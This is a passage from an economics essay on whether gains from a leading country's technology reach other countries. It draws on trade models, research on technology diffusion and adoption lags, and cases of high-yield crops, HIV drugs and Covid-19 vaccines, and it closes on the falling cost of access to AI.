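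If they are right, Krugman was too quick to dismiss the idea that nations compete. In their argument, a leader's interests conflict with those of countries that are catching up, which stand to gain by taking over its industries. The argument gives a leader no economic reason to hold back the poorest countries.

Critics mostly accepted the theory but doubted its practical importance. At a Wilson Center conference in 2006, Phillip Swagel of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China's rise had benefited American consumers through lower prices. Edward Graham of the Peterson Institute for International Economics warned against basing policy on a theory that later work might replace. Graham's caution would apply to almost any economic theory, but economists could test Swagel's claim with data.

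### Evidence from China's growth

Di Giovanni and colleagues compared a catch-up in China's weakest industries with equal growth across all its industries, and found that Samuelson's conjecture failed for most countries. The United States gained 0.178% from the catch-up and 0.014% from equal growth. Of the 74 countries other than China, only Switzerland, Norway and Nigeria lost from the catch-up, each by less than 0.1%.

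The result differs from Samuelson's because his example has only two countries. Americans in his example can buy only from themselves or from China, so they lose if China becomes more like the United States. When they can also buy from dozens of other countries, China's similarity to the average of all their suppliers matters more than its similarity to the United States. Catching up in its weak industries made China less like that average, and therefore a more useful trading partner.

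Samuelson's mechanism still had some effect in the simulation, since countries gained less if China's pattern of strengths moved closer to their own. The simulated catch-up was also far from complete, with Chinese industries rising from an average of about 34% of the productivity of the world's best to about 39%. The simulation therefore shows little about what would happen if China equalled or overtook the leaders, which is what worries American politicians. Writing on the Conversable Economist blog, the managing editor of the journal that published Samuelson's article accepted that the conjecture seemed not to hold in a full model of world trade, but noted that one set of simulations is not proof.

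Hsieh and Ossa found little sign of the harmful pattern in China's productivity growth between 1995 and 2007. That growth was only weakly related to whether China exported or imported an industry's goods, so Hicks's rule predicted no large effect on other countries. In the version of their model that lets firms enter and leave industries, the growth raised China's real income by about 254%, while South Korea gained 0.23%, Canada lost 0.23% and the United States was unaffected. In the version without entry and exit, Canada gained 0.05%. The effects abroad are too close to zero for the model to show which countries lost.

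The best statistical evidence for losses comes from individual industries. Bitzer, Görg and Schröder (2008), in *Can trade really hurt?*, used data on 17 rich countries from 1973 to 2000 to test whether industries lose output when their exports carry knowledge abroad. They measured the knowledge embodied in each industry's exports by multiplying the industry's accumulated stock of research spending by the share of output it exported. They then tested whether this measure predicted output after accounting for capital, labour, materials and several kinds of research.

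Industries with 10% more knowledge embodied in exports had about 0.15% less output, and those with 10% more knowledge carried by investment abroad had about 0.08% less. Exports to the other large rich economies, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe had no detectable effect. The negative effect came from exports to developing Asia, specifically China (including Hong Kong and Taiwan), although the estimate for China alone was only marginally significant. The United States did not suffer more than other countries from its exports to Asia.

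This is weak evidence that knowledge leaking abroad makes a country poorer. Output is the denominator of the export share, so if output falls for an unrelated reason while exports hold steady, the measure of embodied knowledge rises. That could produce a negative relationship even if no knowledge leaked. This problem doesn't readily explain why exports to China should differ from exports to rich countries, so the finding may still reflect a real effect. But the study measures industry output, while welfare depends on the whole economy. In Ruffin and Jones's example, the leader's income rises even though its export industry vanishes.

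### American towns and Indian weavers

Some people can lose a lot even when the average effect is near zero. If everyone starts with the same income, and 1% of people lose a fifth of theirs while the rest gain 0.5%, average income rises by about 0.3%. *The China Syndrome* (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, documented losses of this kind by comparing American local labour markets with more and less exposure to Chinese imports. It found lower wages and higher unemployment in the more exposed areas, and attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition.

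Their comparison can't show whether Americans as a whole lost, because it measures how exposed areas did relative to others, and people in every area could buy the cheaper goods. Better Chinese technology alone would have caused only part of the exposed areas' losses. China's exports grew mainly in industries where it was already strong, but its productivity didn't grow especially fast in those industries. Hsieh and Ossa infer that falling trade barriers probably explain this pattern. The losses therefore show what can happen when a large, low-wage country joins world trade.

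Economists often answer that the winners could compensate the losers. Samuelson asked why anyone should accept this if there is no evidence that the winners have paid or will pay. Glick and Lozada (2025), in *The Flawed Welfare Foundations of Pro-Free Trade Arguments*, make the same objection to treating a country's total gain as its welfare. The objection is sound, but it concerns how a country shares its gains, and the country's own government has far more control over that than the technologically leading state does.

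The decline of Indian textiles is a harder case, because Britain, the technological leader, also came to govern India. In the early eighteenth century, India exported cotton cloth to Britain and many other places. By the middle of the nineteenth, it had lost its export markets and much of its home market, mainly to British producers. British inventors had mechanised the production of a good that Britain used to import, and under Hicks's rule this kind of progress harms trading partners.

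David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson argue in *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th Century India* (2008) that British machines explain only part of the decline of India's textile industry, which began before factory-made cloth was a serious threat. As the Mughal Empire broke up, farming became less productive, and droughts made this worse. Grain became more expensive, so textile workers needed higher wages to buy it, and Indian cloth lost some of its price advantage. From about 1810, British factories were the main cause, because their rising productivity drove down the price of cloth worldwide.

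Colonial rule added to the harm that British technology did to Indian textile workers. Britain had restricted imports of Indian cottons in the eighteenth century, when its own producers could not yet match them, and in the nineteenth the colonial authorities let British cloth into India at low duties. An Indian government free to set its own tariffs could have slowed the decline of hand production or helped local firms to mechanise sooner. But hand production of textiles also shrank in the Ottoman Empire, which Britain did not govern, so cheap factory cloth would probably have put many Indian spinners and weavers out of work under any government. The comparison is imperfect, because an 1838 treaty with Britain kept Ottoman import duties low.

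The collapse of India's textile industry doesn't by itself show that the average Indian became poorer. Households that bought cloth benefited from the lower price, while families that lived by spinning and weaving could lose most of their income. The new technology also eventually reached India in the 1850s, when Indian entrepreneurs in Bombay began building cotton mills equipped with British machines.

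## How much of a country's growth comes from technology invented abroad?

When entrepreneurs in Bombay equipped their mills with British machines, they made Indian workers more productive. Trade models treat such gains as domestic, but since the early 1990s economists have tried to measure how much of one country's growth comes from research in others.

Most countries do too little research to grow quickly on their own inventions. In 1995, the seven largest industrial economies accounted for about 84% of the world's spending on research and development, according to *International Technology Diffusion*, a survey of the evidence by Keller (2004).

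### Why ideas spread

Economists call technology non-rival because an extra user costs almost nothing and doesn't stop anyone else from using it. Unlike a tractor, which can plough only one field at a time, a method of building tractors can be used by any number of factories at once. When a foreign firm copies an invention, the inventor may lose sales but can still use the idea.

Inventors use secrecy or patents to keep others from using their inventions, but neither works fully. A rival can buy a product and study how it works. A patent gives its holder a temporary legal monopoly, but only in the country that grants it, and the holder must publish a technical description in return. Eaton (1999) points out in *Technology and the Global Economy* that imitation is also hard to detect and expensive to fight in court, especially abroad.

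Copying has costs too. Written instructions cover only part of a technology, and people usually learn the rest, which economists call tacit knowledge, by working alongside someone who already knows it. Keller cites a study by David Teece of companies that moved technology between their own plants. The transfer accounted for almost 20% of the average project's total cost, even though both sides wanted it to succeed.

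### Tracing ideas through patents

Nobody records when a French factory starts using a Japanese idea, so Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum, whose trade model appeared earlier, looked for indirect evidence in patents. Inventors have to pay for a separate patent in each country, so they have little reason to apply in Japan unless someone there is likely to use the invention. In 1988, Japanese inventors filed 29,613 patent applications in the United States, German inventors 12,483 and French inventors 4,901.

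These counts measure the flow of ideas only indirectly, because inventors also favour countries with large markets, low fees and strong legal protection. Eaton and Kortum (1994), in *International Patenting and Technology Diffusion*, built a model to separate these influences. In the model, researchers produce ideas of varying quality, each improving one of the many inputs that firms use. Each idea reaches every country after a random delay, and a country adopts it only if it beats the best method already in use there. The inventor applies for a patent if the expected profit from slowing imitators exceeds the cost. If inventors from country A file more patents in country B than B's market size, fees and legal protection would explain, Eaton and Kortum infer that A's ideas reach B quickly.

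Eaton and Kortum fitted this model to data on patents, researchers and manufacturing productivity in the five countries that did most of the world's research, then calculated how much of each country's productivity growth came from research in each of the five. They attributed about half of American growth to foreign technology (42% in their detailed breakdown), yet American inventors earned 98% of their revenue at home. Inventors in the other four countries earned at least 80% of the value of their inventions at home. A country could therefore get much of its growth from foreign research while paying foreign inventors very little. Patents did little to change this, because in the fitted model a foreign patent lowered the yearly risk of imitation only from 22.6% to 22.1%.

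A later version, Eaton and Kortum's *International technology diffusion* (1999), produced larger foreign shares for every country except the United States. The table compares the two versions, taking the 1999 paper's shares from Keller's survey and his earlier one, *International Technology Diffusion* (2001).

| Country | Growth due to foreign research, 1994 version | Growth due to foreign research, 1999 version |
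|---|---|---|
| United States | 42% | about 40% |
| Japan | 35% | about 65% |
| Germany | 62% | 84% |
| France | 78% | 87% |
| United Kingdom | 70% | 89% |

The two versions also differ on which countries supplied the ideas. In the 1994 version, Germany and Japan each contributed more to growth abroad than the United States did. In the 1999 version, the United States and Japan together accounted for at least two-thirds of growth in all five countries. The later version is easier to believe, because in the earlier one American ideas reached Japan at a rate of 0.003 a year, which implies an average delay of more than 300 years. The average rate between countries in the 1999 version was 0.088 a year, which implies a delay of about 11 years.

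Keller objects that this method shows how much technology must have flowed between countries if the model is right, but doesn't test the model itself. Giovanni Peri worked with a similar model but imposed fewer assumptions, and found that the stocks of technology it implied had no significant effect on productivity. The exact percentages therefore deserve little confidence. The broader finding, that most growth in middle-sized rich countries comes from foreign research, has some support from studies that don't use patents.

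### Research spending, imports and distance

In *International R&D Spillovers*, Coe and Helpman (1993) compared productivity in 22 countries with each country's own accumulated research spending and that of its trading partners. They gave more weight to the partners from which a country imported most. If imports carry technology, countries that buy from partners that have spent heavily on research should be more productive.

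Coe and Helpman found that in the seven largest economies, 10% more domestic research was associated with about 2.2% higher productivity, and 10% more foreign research with about 0.6%. In the smaller countries, foreign research mattered more, with 10% more of it associated with about 1.2% higher productivity, compared with 0.8% for domestic research. They concluded that about a quarter of the worldwide benefits of research in the seven largest economies went to those economies' trading partners.

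The main criticism came from Keller, who replaced the real import figures with random ones and got equally strong results. If made-up trade patterns work as well as real ones, the study can't show that imports carry the technology. David Coe and Alexander Hoffmaister replied that Keller's random weights were so similar that they amounted to a simple average of all foreign research. With weights that varied more, the effect of foreign research almost vanished. In *International R&D Spillovers and Institutions* (2008), Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister repeated the analysis with 24 countries and data up to 2004. The original results broadly held, and the import-based measure now did better than a simple average.

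A more basic problem is that research spending and productivity both rose almost everywhere during these decades, so they would appear related even if neither affected the other. Keller reports that Coe and Helpman's estimate of the foreign effect shrank by about 60% when they allowed for a general upward trend. The later study used statistical methods designed for such data, which makes a purely accidental relationship less likely. The evidence that foreign research raises productivity is fairly good, but it's much less clear how much of the effect comes through imports.

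Keller also tested whether distance matters, by relating productivity in nine mostly small rich countries to research in the five largest research economies. The effect of foreign research fell by half with every 1,200 kilometres, so only about 3% would remain at 6,000 kilometres, and Australia would gain almost nothing from any of the five. That seems too extreme. According to Coe and colleagues, productivity grew by 46% in Australia between 1971 and 2004, compared with 32% in the United States, which could hardly have happened if Australia had been nearly cut off from foreign ideas.

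Distance probably slows the spread of ideas, but less than it used to. Keller found that the effect weakened substantially between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. It may also be weak in some industries. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow studied eight generations of semiconductors introduced between 1974 and 1992, and found that foreign firms learned about as much from American firms' production experience as other American firms did.

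Keller concludes that foreign technology accounts for 90% or more of productivity growth in most countries. For poor countries this is an extrapolation, because there is very little comparable data on their research. The figure also partly reflects size, since a country that does a tiny share of the world's research will get most of its ideas from elsewhere. Small countries' own research still contributes more to their growth than their size would suggest. In Keller's comparison of eight rich countries, the Netherlands produced 2.2% of the combined output, but Dutch research accounted for about 4.7% of Dutch productivity growth. The United States produced 48% of the output, and its own research accounted for about 60% of its productivity growth.

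### Who keeps the value of an invention

An inventing country could still benefit far more than other countries if its companies kept most of the value of their inventions. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimated how much of that value American innovators kept between 1948 and 2001, counting only profits above the normal return on an investment of similar risk. Profit margins widened only slightly when productivity grew faster, whereas they should have widened noticeably if innovators had kept a large share of the gains. This implied that innovators at first kept between 5% and 10% of the savings from new technology.

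Suppose an invention lowers the cost of making a product from $100 to $80. If the innovator keeps 7% of the saving, the price falls to $81.40, so the innovator gains $1.40 on each unit and the buyer gains $18.60. The innovator's share shrinks as rivals imitate the invention or replace it with something better. Nordhaus assumed that it shrinks by about 20% a year, which would leave 2.6% of the saving after five years and less than 1% after ten. Innovators keep about 2.2% of an innovation's total value over its whole life, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, NBER's summary of Nordhaus's study.

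The rest goes mainly to users, who may live anywhere. Foreigners benefit if they import the cheaper product, or if a local firm copies the method and has to compete on price. But the estimate uses only American data, so it can't measure how much of the value went abroad. Nordhaus notes that ideas flowing in and out of the country distort the result, and that it is hard to determine in which direction.

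The 2.2% is also an average over industries that differ greatly. Drug companies appear to keep a substantial share of the value of new medicines while their patents last, whereas farmers and farm equipment makers have earned no unusual profits from very rapid productivity growth. The small average share makes it less likely that foreign companies usually keep the gains from new technology, but it is much weaker evidence that the gains will be shared when only one company can supply a technology.

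### The same growth rate at different levels of income

The few countries that do most of the research have not pulled steadily away from other rich countries. Eaton observed in 1999 that rich countries had grown at very similar rates over the previous two decades, and that the gaps between their productivity levels had stayed fairly stable. France and Germany were about equally productive, although Germany did roughly twice as much research relative to its size.

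Eaton and Kortum compared trade and the spread of ideas in a single model and found that trade alone couldn't account for the high growth of countries that invented relatively little. They concluded that the major economies grew at similar rates because ideas spread between them. Their *Engines of Growth* (1997) also attributes growth since the Second World War mainly to countries adopting more productive technologies, and less to the accumulation of machines and buildings in itself.

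Their model predicts that all countries eventually grow at the same rate, because a country that is behind can use a larger share of the ideas that reach it. Suppose half as many ideas reach a follower each year as reach the leader. Over time, the follower accumulates half as many, so each new one is twice as likely to improve on what it already uses. The follower therefore makes as many improvements a year as the leader. With the numbers in the 1994 version, its productivity would settle at about 65% of the leader's.

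A country's productivity rank depends on how quickly it adopts ideas. If the best available technology raises productivity by 2% a year and a country is always 20 years behind, its productivity stays at about 67% of the leader's. Shortening the delay to 10 years raises it to about 82%. Much of the delay depends on conditions inside the country. For example, Coe and colleagues found that countries with better universities and fewer obstacles to doing business gained more from foreign research.

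Every country depends on the world frontier, meaning the best technology in use anywhere. If growth at the frontier slowed from 2% to 1.5% a year for 50 years, productivity would end up about 22% lower in the leading country and, if technology took as long to spread as before, eventually in every follower. But it doesn't matter to a follower which country is at the frontier, provided that a new leader produces as many good ideas and they spread as fast. This is a serious problem for the strong claim that one state's lead decides welfare elsewhere. A change of leader could still matter because distance might slow the spread of ideas to some followers, or because the new leader might do less research than the old one, in which case everyone would lose.

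Eaton and Kortum simulated what would happen if almost no ideas passed between the United States and the other four countries. In the long run, growth fell from 3.6% to 3.3% a year. Over 50 years, that difference would leave productivity about 13% lower. In the trade models, no country would lose nearly that much if China had not caught up. The simulation probably understates the loss to the other four countries, because it uses the 1994 estimates, in which American ideas spread implausibly slowly. American productivity eventually fell to less than a tenth of the others', because the United States lost access to the research of four countries while they lost access to the research of only one. These losses come from cutting off a source of ideas, which a change of leader would not do by itself.

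### The assumption that ideas leak

All this depends on ideas spreading beyond the country that has them. Eaton and Kortum assume that every idea eventually reaches every country, at a pace nobody can change. In their model, a patent affects who profits from an idea but not when a country starts to use it. The model therefore can't represent a government that deliberately keeps an important technology from foreigners, and its prediction that all countries end up growing at the same rate is partly a result of this assumption.

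In the main version of their model in *The Global Diffusion of Ideas*, Buera and Oberfield (2020) instead assume that producers get new ideas from the foreign firms that sell in their country, so anything that blocks trade also blocks learning. Allowing for this more than doubles the estimated gains from trade, and the model accounts for more than a third of the productivity growth in China, South Korea and Taiwan between 1962 and 2000. The first imports into a closed economy bring the best ideas, because only very productive foreign firms can overcome high trade barriers. A moderate tariff would therefore do limited damage to learning, but a ban on a leader's most advanced products could do much more damage, since foreigners have the most to learn from those products.

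We can't tell from either model how fast ideas would spread if a leader tried to stop them. Eaton and Kortum's estimates, like Coe and Helpman's, come mostly from rich market economies that traded heavily with one another and where inventors published their methods in patents. If knowledge about advanced AI spreads more slowly than other knowledge did among these countries, the leader's decisions about whom to share it with could matter much more than they did for earlier technologies.

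## Why do some countries benefit from a new technology decades after others?

A technology can arrive in a country long before most people there use it. A ministry might install a country's first telephones in 1900, while most households wait until 1990. Economists can separate the arrival from the wait that follows by counting the machines themselves, but not by using data on patents and research spending. They distinguish the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country, from the intensity of use, how much people use the technology once it has arrived.

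### Shorter lags, wider gaps in use

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person. An earlier draft (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) also noted that Japan, and later the East Asian Tigers, caught up with rich countries while their adoption lags were shrinking.

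In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) measured how intensively countries use a technology as well as when it arrives. They studied 25 technologies, from the spinning machines of the late eighteenth century to the internet, in 139 countries. For each technology, they plotted a measure of use, such as the number of telephone lines, relative to the size of the economy over time. The curve usually rises fast at first and then more slowly. If one country's curve has the same shape as another's but sits further to the right, the technology arrived there later. If the curve sits lower, people there use the technology less, even after many years.

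The table gives averages for some of the technologies. These averages include Western countries, so the gap between the West and the rest of the world is larger than it appears here.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag | Use in the average country, as a share of the Western level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 73 years | 63% |
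| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48% |
| Tractor | 1892 | 57 years | 30% |
| Mobile phone | 1973 | 14 years | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

According to Comin and Mestieri's fitted trends, a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach the 17 countries they call Western (a group that includes Japan) and about 79 years to reach the others. For a technology invented in 1983, the lags were about 11 and 14 years. But use outside the West fell from 55% of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 to about 24% for one invented in 1983, although individual technologies vary a lot around this trend.

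Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates of adoption lags and of how much countries used each technology into a growth model, the model produced about 75% of this increase. In the nineteenth century, lags and differences in use contributed about equally to the widening gap. In the twentieth, shrinking lags helped poorer countries, but the growing difference in use more than offset this. If that difference had stayed at its early level, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

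The 75% may overstate how much low use of technology causes poverty, because poverty also causes low use. Comin and Mestieri adjust for income, and when they let demand for technology rise faster than income, the share falls only to 67%. But their model can't rule out that bad schools or a predatory government keep both use and income low. The finding about timing is more secure. New technologies were reaching poor countries fairly quickly by the late twentieth century, so slow arrival can't explain most of the income gap.

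The gap in use may have begun to narrow. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones and renewable energy. The average lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Developing economies still used technologies at 53% of the level in advanced economies, but the gap was starting to shrink for the newest technologies. Because these have had little time to spread, the narrowing is much less certain than the earlier divergence.

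### What people need before they can use a technology

Comin and Mestieri measured the growing gap in use but did not explain it. They doubted that newer technologies are more expensive to adopt, because the capital a technology requires has no clear relation to when it was invented. Geography has not changed, and the quality of institutions has become more similar across countries, so it is hard to attribute the growing gap to any one condition. But several conditions clearly affect whether people can use a particular technology.

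The most obvious reason for the delay is a lack of skills. Workers have to learn to operate and repair new equipment, and firms often have to reorganise before it saves them any money. Most modern equipment also needs electricity, which spread slowly and unevenly. Cars need roads, fuel and garages. Finance matters too, because a farmer who can't get a loan can't buy a tractor, even one that would pay for itself in four years.

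Institutions can block a technology that people have the skills and money to use. Producers who would lose business may persuade the government to tax or restrict it. Comin and Mestieri model such obstacles as a tax on the technology. A technology must also suit local needs. For example, a seed bred for irrigated fields does little for a farmer who depends on rain.

Countries that use one technology heavily tend to use others heavily too, as Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*. Since the technologies came from several countries, this suggests that general conditions at home matter more than ties to any one inventing country. Income is one of those conditions, but it is unlikely to explain everything, because use of a typical technology varies about five times as much between countries as income does.

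### Ding's theory of great powers

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that one great power overtakes others by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than they do, regardless of who invented it. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, keep improving and have uses in most industries. The more common view is that states rise by dominating a few new industries.

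Ding's main examples are Germany and Japan. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the leading chemical industry, but the United States pulled ahead in productivity because machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through American manufacturing. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics, but American firms used computers across far more of the economy. Ding attributes such differences largely to training that gives many people practical engineering skills, such as the evening lectures of British mechanics' institutes and modern computer science degrees.

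*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a journal roundtable in which several scholars assess Ding's book. Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works only in retrospect, since nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Ding replies that patents give early signs, for instance when the vocabulary of one technology appears in many kinds of patents. David Kang offers a simpler explanation for Japan, which is that its population was too small for its economy to match the American one. Ding answers that Japan's output reached 71% of the American level. That makes Japan a serious rival, but it doesn't show that the slow spread of computers held it back.

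For countries that will never be great powers, the most important criticism comes from Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who think Ding may undervalue the international system. If a country depends on foreign platforms, standards or suppliers, good training at home won't be enough. Ding is also explaining national power rather than how well people live. His theory still weakens the assumption that the inventing country automatically gains most. Ding applies this to AI, arguing that American officials worry too much about stopping leaks to China and too little about training people to use the technology.

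Delays in access to high-yield crops, HIV drugs and Covid-19 vaccines show how waiting for a technology can harm people, because food or survival was at stake. Average lags and national rankings show little of this harm.

### High-yield crops

In the 1950s and 1960s, plant breeders developed wheat and rice with short, stiff stems. Traditional varieties tended to fall over when farmers used a lot of fertiliser, but the new ones could carry a heavy head of grain. Much of the work took place in Mexico, where the American Rockefeller Foundation paid for a wheat programme, and at the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, which foundations and aid agencies financed. According to *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021), the donors wanted to help newly independent countries and also feared rural revolutions during the Cold War.

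The institutes gave the varieties away, and farmers could save the seed, sell it or share it with neighbours. Developing countries outside Mexico first received the new wheat and rice in 1965. By 1970, farmers in Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Pakistan had planted nearly 10 million hectares of the new wheat, and by 1978 it covered about two-thirds of those countries' wheat land.

Farmers who grew crops other than wheat, rice and maize waited much longer for improved varieties, even though nobody was withholding them. Improved sorghum, millet and barley mostly arrived in the 1980s, and most improved root crops came later still. Scientists in rich countries had been improving wheat, rice and maize for decades, so breeders working on those crops started with good plants and understood their genetics well. Cassava and millet mattered little to farmers in rich countries, so breeders had no such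 start with them. The delay shortened only when donors paid for research on these crops, beginning with new institutes in Nigeria and Colombia in 1967.

Gollin and colleagues used the staggered release dates of improved crop varieties to estimate their effects. They compared crops that had improved varieties with crops that didn't yet have them, in 90 developing countries. Then they estimated how much each country stood to gain from the crops it already grew, and compared this with its later growth. The new varieties raised food crop yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010. If their introduction had started ten years later, income per person in these countries would have been 17% lower in 2010. The lost output would have totaled about $83 trillion, roughly a year of world production. The developing world would also have had 223 million more people, because higher yields led families to have fewer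 children.

A loss of 17% is far larger than the effect of China's growth on other countries through trade, which was about 1% at most. The 17% estimate may be too high, because much of Asia grew rice and wheat. If Asian economies grew faster after 1965 for unrelated reasons, the comparison between countries would overstate the seeds' effect on income. The estimated effect on yields is more reliable, because it comes from comparing crops within the same country in the same year. Even if the income loss were much smaller, a ten-year delay would be very costly.

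### HIV drugs

From late 1996, patients in rich countries had access to three-drug combinations that made HIV infection a manageable illness rather than a fatal one. Around 2000, these drugs cost $10,000 to $15,000 per patient per year, and only one in a thousand Africans with HIV was receiving treatment, according to *Driving a decade of change* ('t Hoen, Berger and colleagues, 2011).

Western drug companies held the patents, although they had not invented all of the drugs. Researchers at Yale University developed stavudine, for example, and Yale licensed it to Bristol Myers Squibb. In South Africa the branded version cost 34 times as much as the generic (a copy sold by another manufacturer under the drug's chemical name), but the patent kept the generic out. Yale renegotiated the licence in 2001 after students and researchers protested.

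Patent rules differed between countries until the 1994 agreement that founded the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's TRIPS agreement on intellectual property, which rich countries had pushed for, required members to grant 20-year patents on medicines. Some developing countries had several years to comply. India did not have to allow patents on medicines until 2005, so until then Indian firms could legally copy drugs that were patented elsewhere. They could also combine three HIV drugs in one pill, which was harder in rich countries because three different companies owned the patents.

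In early 2001, the Indian company Cipla offered the combination for $350 a year, when the original manufacturers' lowest publicly announced price was about $1,000. In April 2001, after worldwide protests, drug companies dropped a lawsuit against a South African law meant to make medicines cheaper. That November, WTO members declared that governments could interpret TRIPS in ways that protected public health. The declaration strengthened the position of governments that wanted to issue compulsory licences, which let another manufacturer produce a patented drug in return for a payment to the patent holder. Rich countries had used such licences themselves. Canada granted 613 for medicines between 1969 and 1992.

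Lower prices did not immediately bring HIV treatment to most patients. *Medicines and vaccines for the world's poorest*, which reports prices from 2002, cites a World Health Organization (WHO) estimate that 6 million people could benefit immediately but only 300,000 were receiving the drugs. Few African patients could pay even $350. Donors had at first resisted paying for treatment, preferring to fund prevention, but after 2001 the new Global Fund and an American programme called PEPFAR began to finance large purchases. By the end of 2006, 2 million people in developing countries were receiving treatment, about 26% of those who needed it, according to *Evolution of Antiretroviral Drug Costs in Brazil*. The number passed 5 million by about 2010. Generics rose from 15% of PEPFAR's HIV drug purchases in 2005 to 89% in 2008.

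Clinics also had to provide treatment with few doctors. *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa* (Ford, Calmy and Mills, 2011) notes that Malawi had one-hundredth as many doctors per person as the United States. Several African countries trained nurses to manage routine treatment, and randomised trials later confirmed that this worked. The three-in-one pill made this easier, as did WHO guidelines that let clinics start treatment without advanced laboratory tests. Adult deaths in Malawi fell by a third as treatment spread.

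't Hoen and colleagues, several of whom worked for organisations promoting access to medicines, give much of the credit to generic competition. The fall in prices supports them. Still, Indian firms were copying drugs that others had paid to develop, and if every country had allowed this from the start, companies would have had less reason to do the research. That is a weak defence of the prices in Africa, where the companies were selling almost nothing and had little revenue to lose. Brazil faced the same world market as other developing countries, but it made its own versions of unpatented drugs and offered treatment nationally before they did. However, it had tightened its patent law in 1996 under pressure from rich countries, and at one point three patented drugs out of 17 took up 75% of its budget for HIV medicines.

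### Covid-19 vaccines

Companies and universities in several countries, including the United States, Germany, Britain and China, developed Covid-19 vaccines within about a year. The first person outside a trial received a dose on 8 December 2020. A year later, 69% of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with less than 4% in low-income countries.

In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) fitted a model of the epidemic to deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, then reran it without vaccines. They estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths that year based on officially reported Covid-19 deaths, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. The second figure is probably closer to the truth because many poor countries record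 only a fraction of deaths, though researchers had to estimate excess deaths where no records existed.

About 8 million of the 19.8 million deaths that COVID-19 vaccines prevented were in high-income countries, and only 180,000 were in low-income countries. COVAX, an international scheme for sharing vaccines, had aimed to vaccinate 20% of people in poorer countries by the end of 2021, and the WHO had set a target of 40% for every country. Watson and colleagues estimated how many more deaths meeting these targets would have prevented.

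| Target | Further deaths prevented worldwide | Further deaths prevented in low-income countries | Increase in deaths prevented in low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in COVAX's poorer countries | 156,900 | 81,750 | 45% |
| 40% in every country | 599,300 | 200,000 | 111% |

Both targets were modest, and higher ones would have saved more people. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* estimates that if 20 low- and lower-middle-income countries had vaccinated as fast as selected rich countries, they would have avoided between 54% and 94% of their Covid-19 deaths in the early months of vaccination. Receiving the same number of doses earlier, as rich countries did, would have prevented between 6% and 50% of those deaths.

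Watson and colleagues assumed extra doses for poor countries without taking any from rich ones, so these numbers don't measure what sharing the existing doses would have achieved. In early 2021 there weren't enough doses for everyone, and sending more to Africa would have left some people elsewhere unprotected for longer. Total deaths could still have been lower if old people in poor countries had been vaccinated before young adults in rich ones.

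Rich countries' purchases were one reason that COVAX fell short. Manufacturers also failed to deliver what they had promised, and some doses arrived too close to their expiry date. In many countries people were reluctant to be vaccinated, and health services lacked the staff and equipment to reach them. Deliveries rose later, but by the end of June 2022 the WHO's African region had received only 40% of the doses it needed to vaccinate 70% of people, according to *COVID-19 Vaccines: How Efficient and Equitable Was the Initial Vaccination Process?*

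Inventors or their funders in rich countries had a head start in all three cases, but people elsewhere were excluded for different reasons. Cassava growers waited because nobody had done the research, HIV patients because of patents and a lack of money, and people in poor countries during the pandemic largely because others had bought the vaccines first. Rich countries had a lot of influence over these causes, which gives some support to the view that technological leadership affects welfare in other states. But the same leading countries could produce very different results, depending on what they financed and which rules they accepted. Indian drug makers and African nurses then greatly increased the number of people who benefited from drugs that their own countries had not invented.

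## Will the gains from advanced AI reach countries that do not build it?

A new AI model can reach users abroad quickly because it doesn't have to be shipped, given out in clinics or planted in season. An essay published by Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, mentions a friend in Benin who uses ChatGPT all the time, partly for advice on trading cryptocurrencies. But quick arrival doesn't guarantee that a country will benefit much, because few people there may use the technology at first. Telephones and tractors, for example, reached most countries long before most people there used them.

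*What will AI do to global inequality* notes that the World Bank describes AI as a lifeline for developing countries, while the UN Development Programme warns of "a new era of rising inequality between countries". The two bodies are partly looking at different things, but much of the disagreement in this field comes from forecasters' different assumptions about how well poor countries will use AI.

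### How a country can gain without building AI

The simplest way for a country to benefit from AI it does not build is to buy access. A company in Accra can pay an American or Chinese developer for each question it sends to a model in a foreign data centre, without owning advanced chips. Access has also become very cheap. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 today would cost about 8 cents next year and 0.6 cents the year after.

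Some prices have fallen even faster. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. These figures hold the level of ability fixed, so they show that existing capabilities quickly get cheaper, though the newest models can stay expensive.

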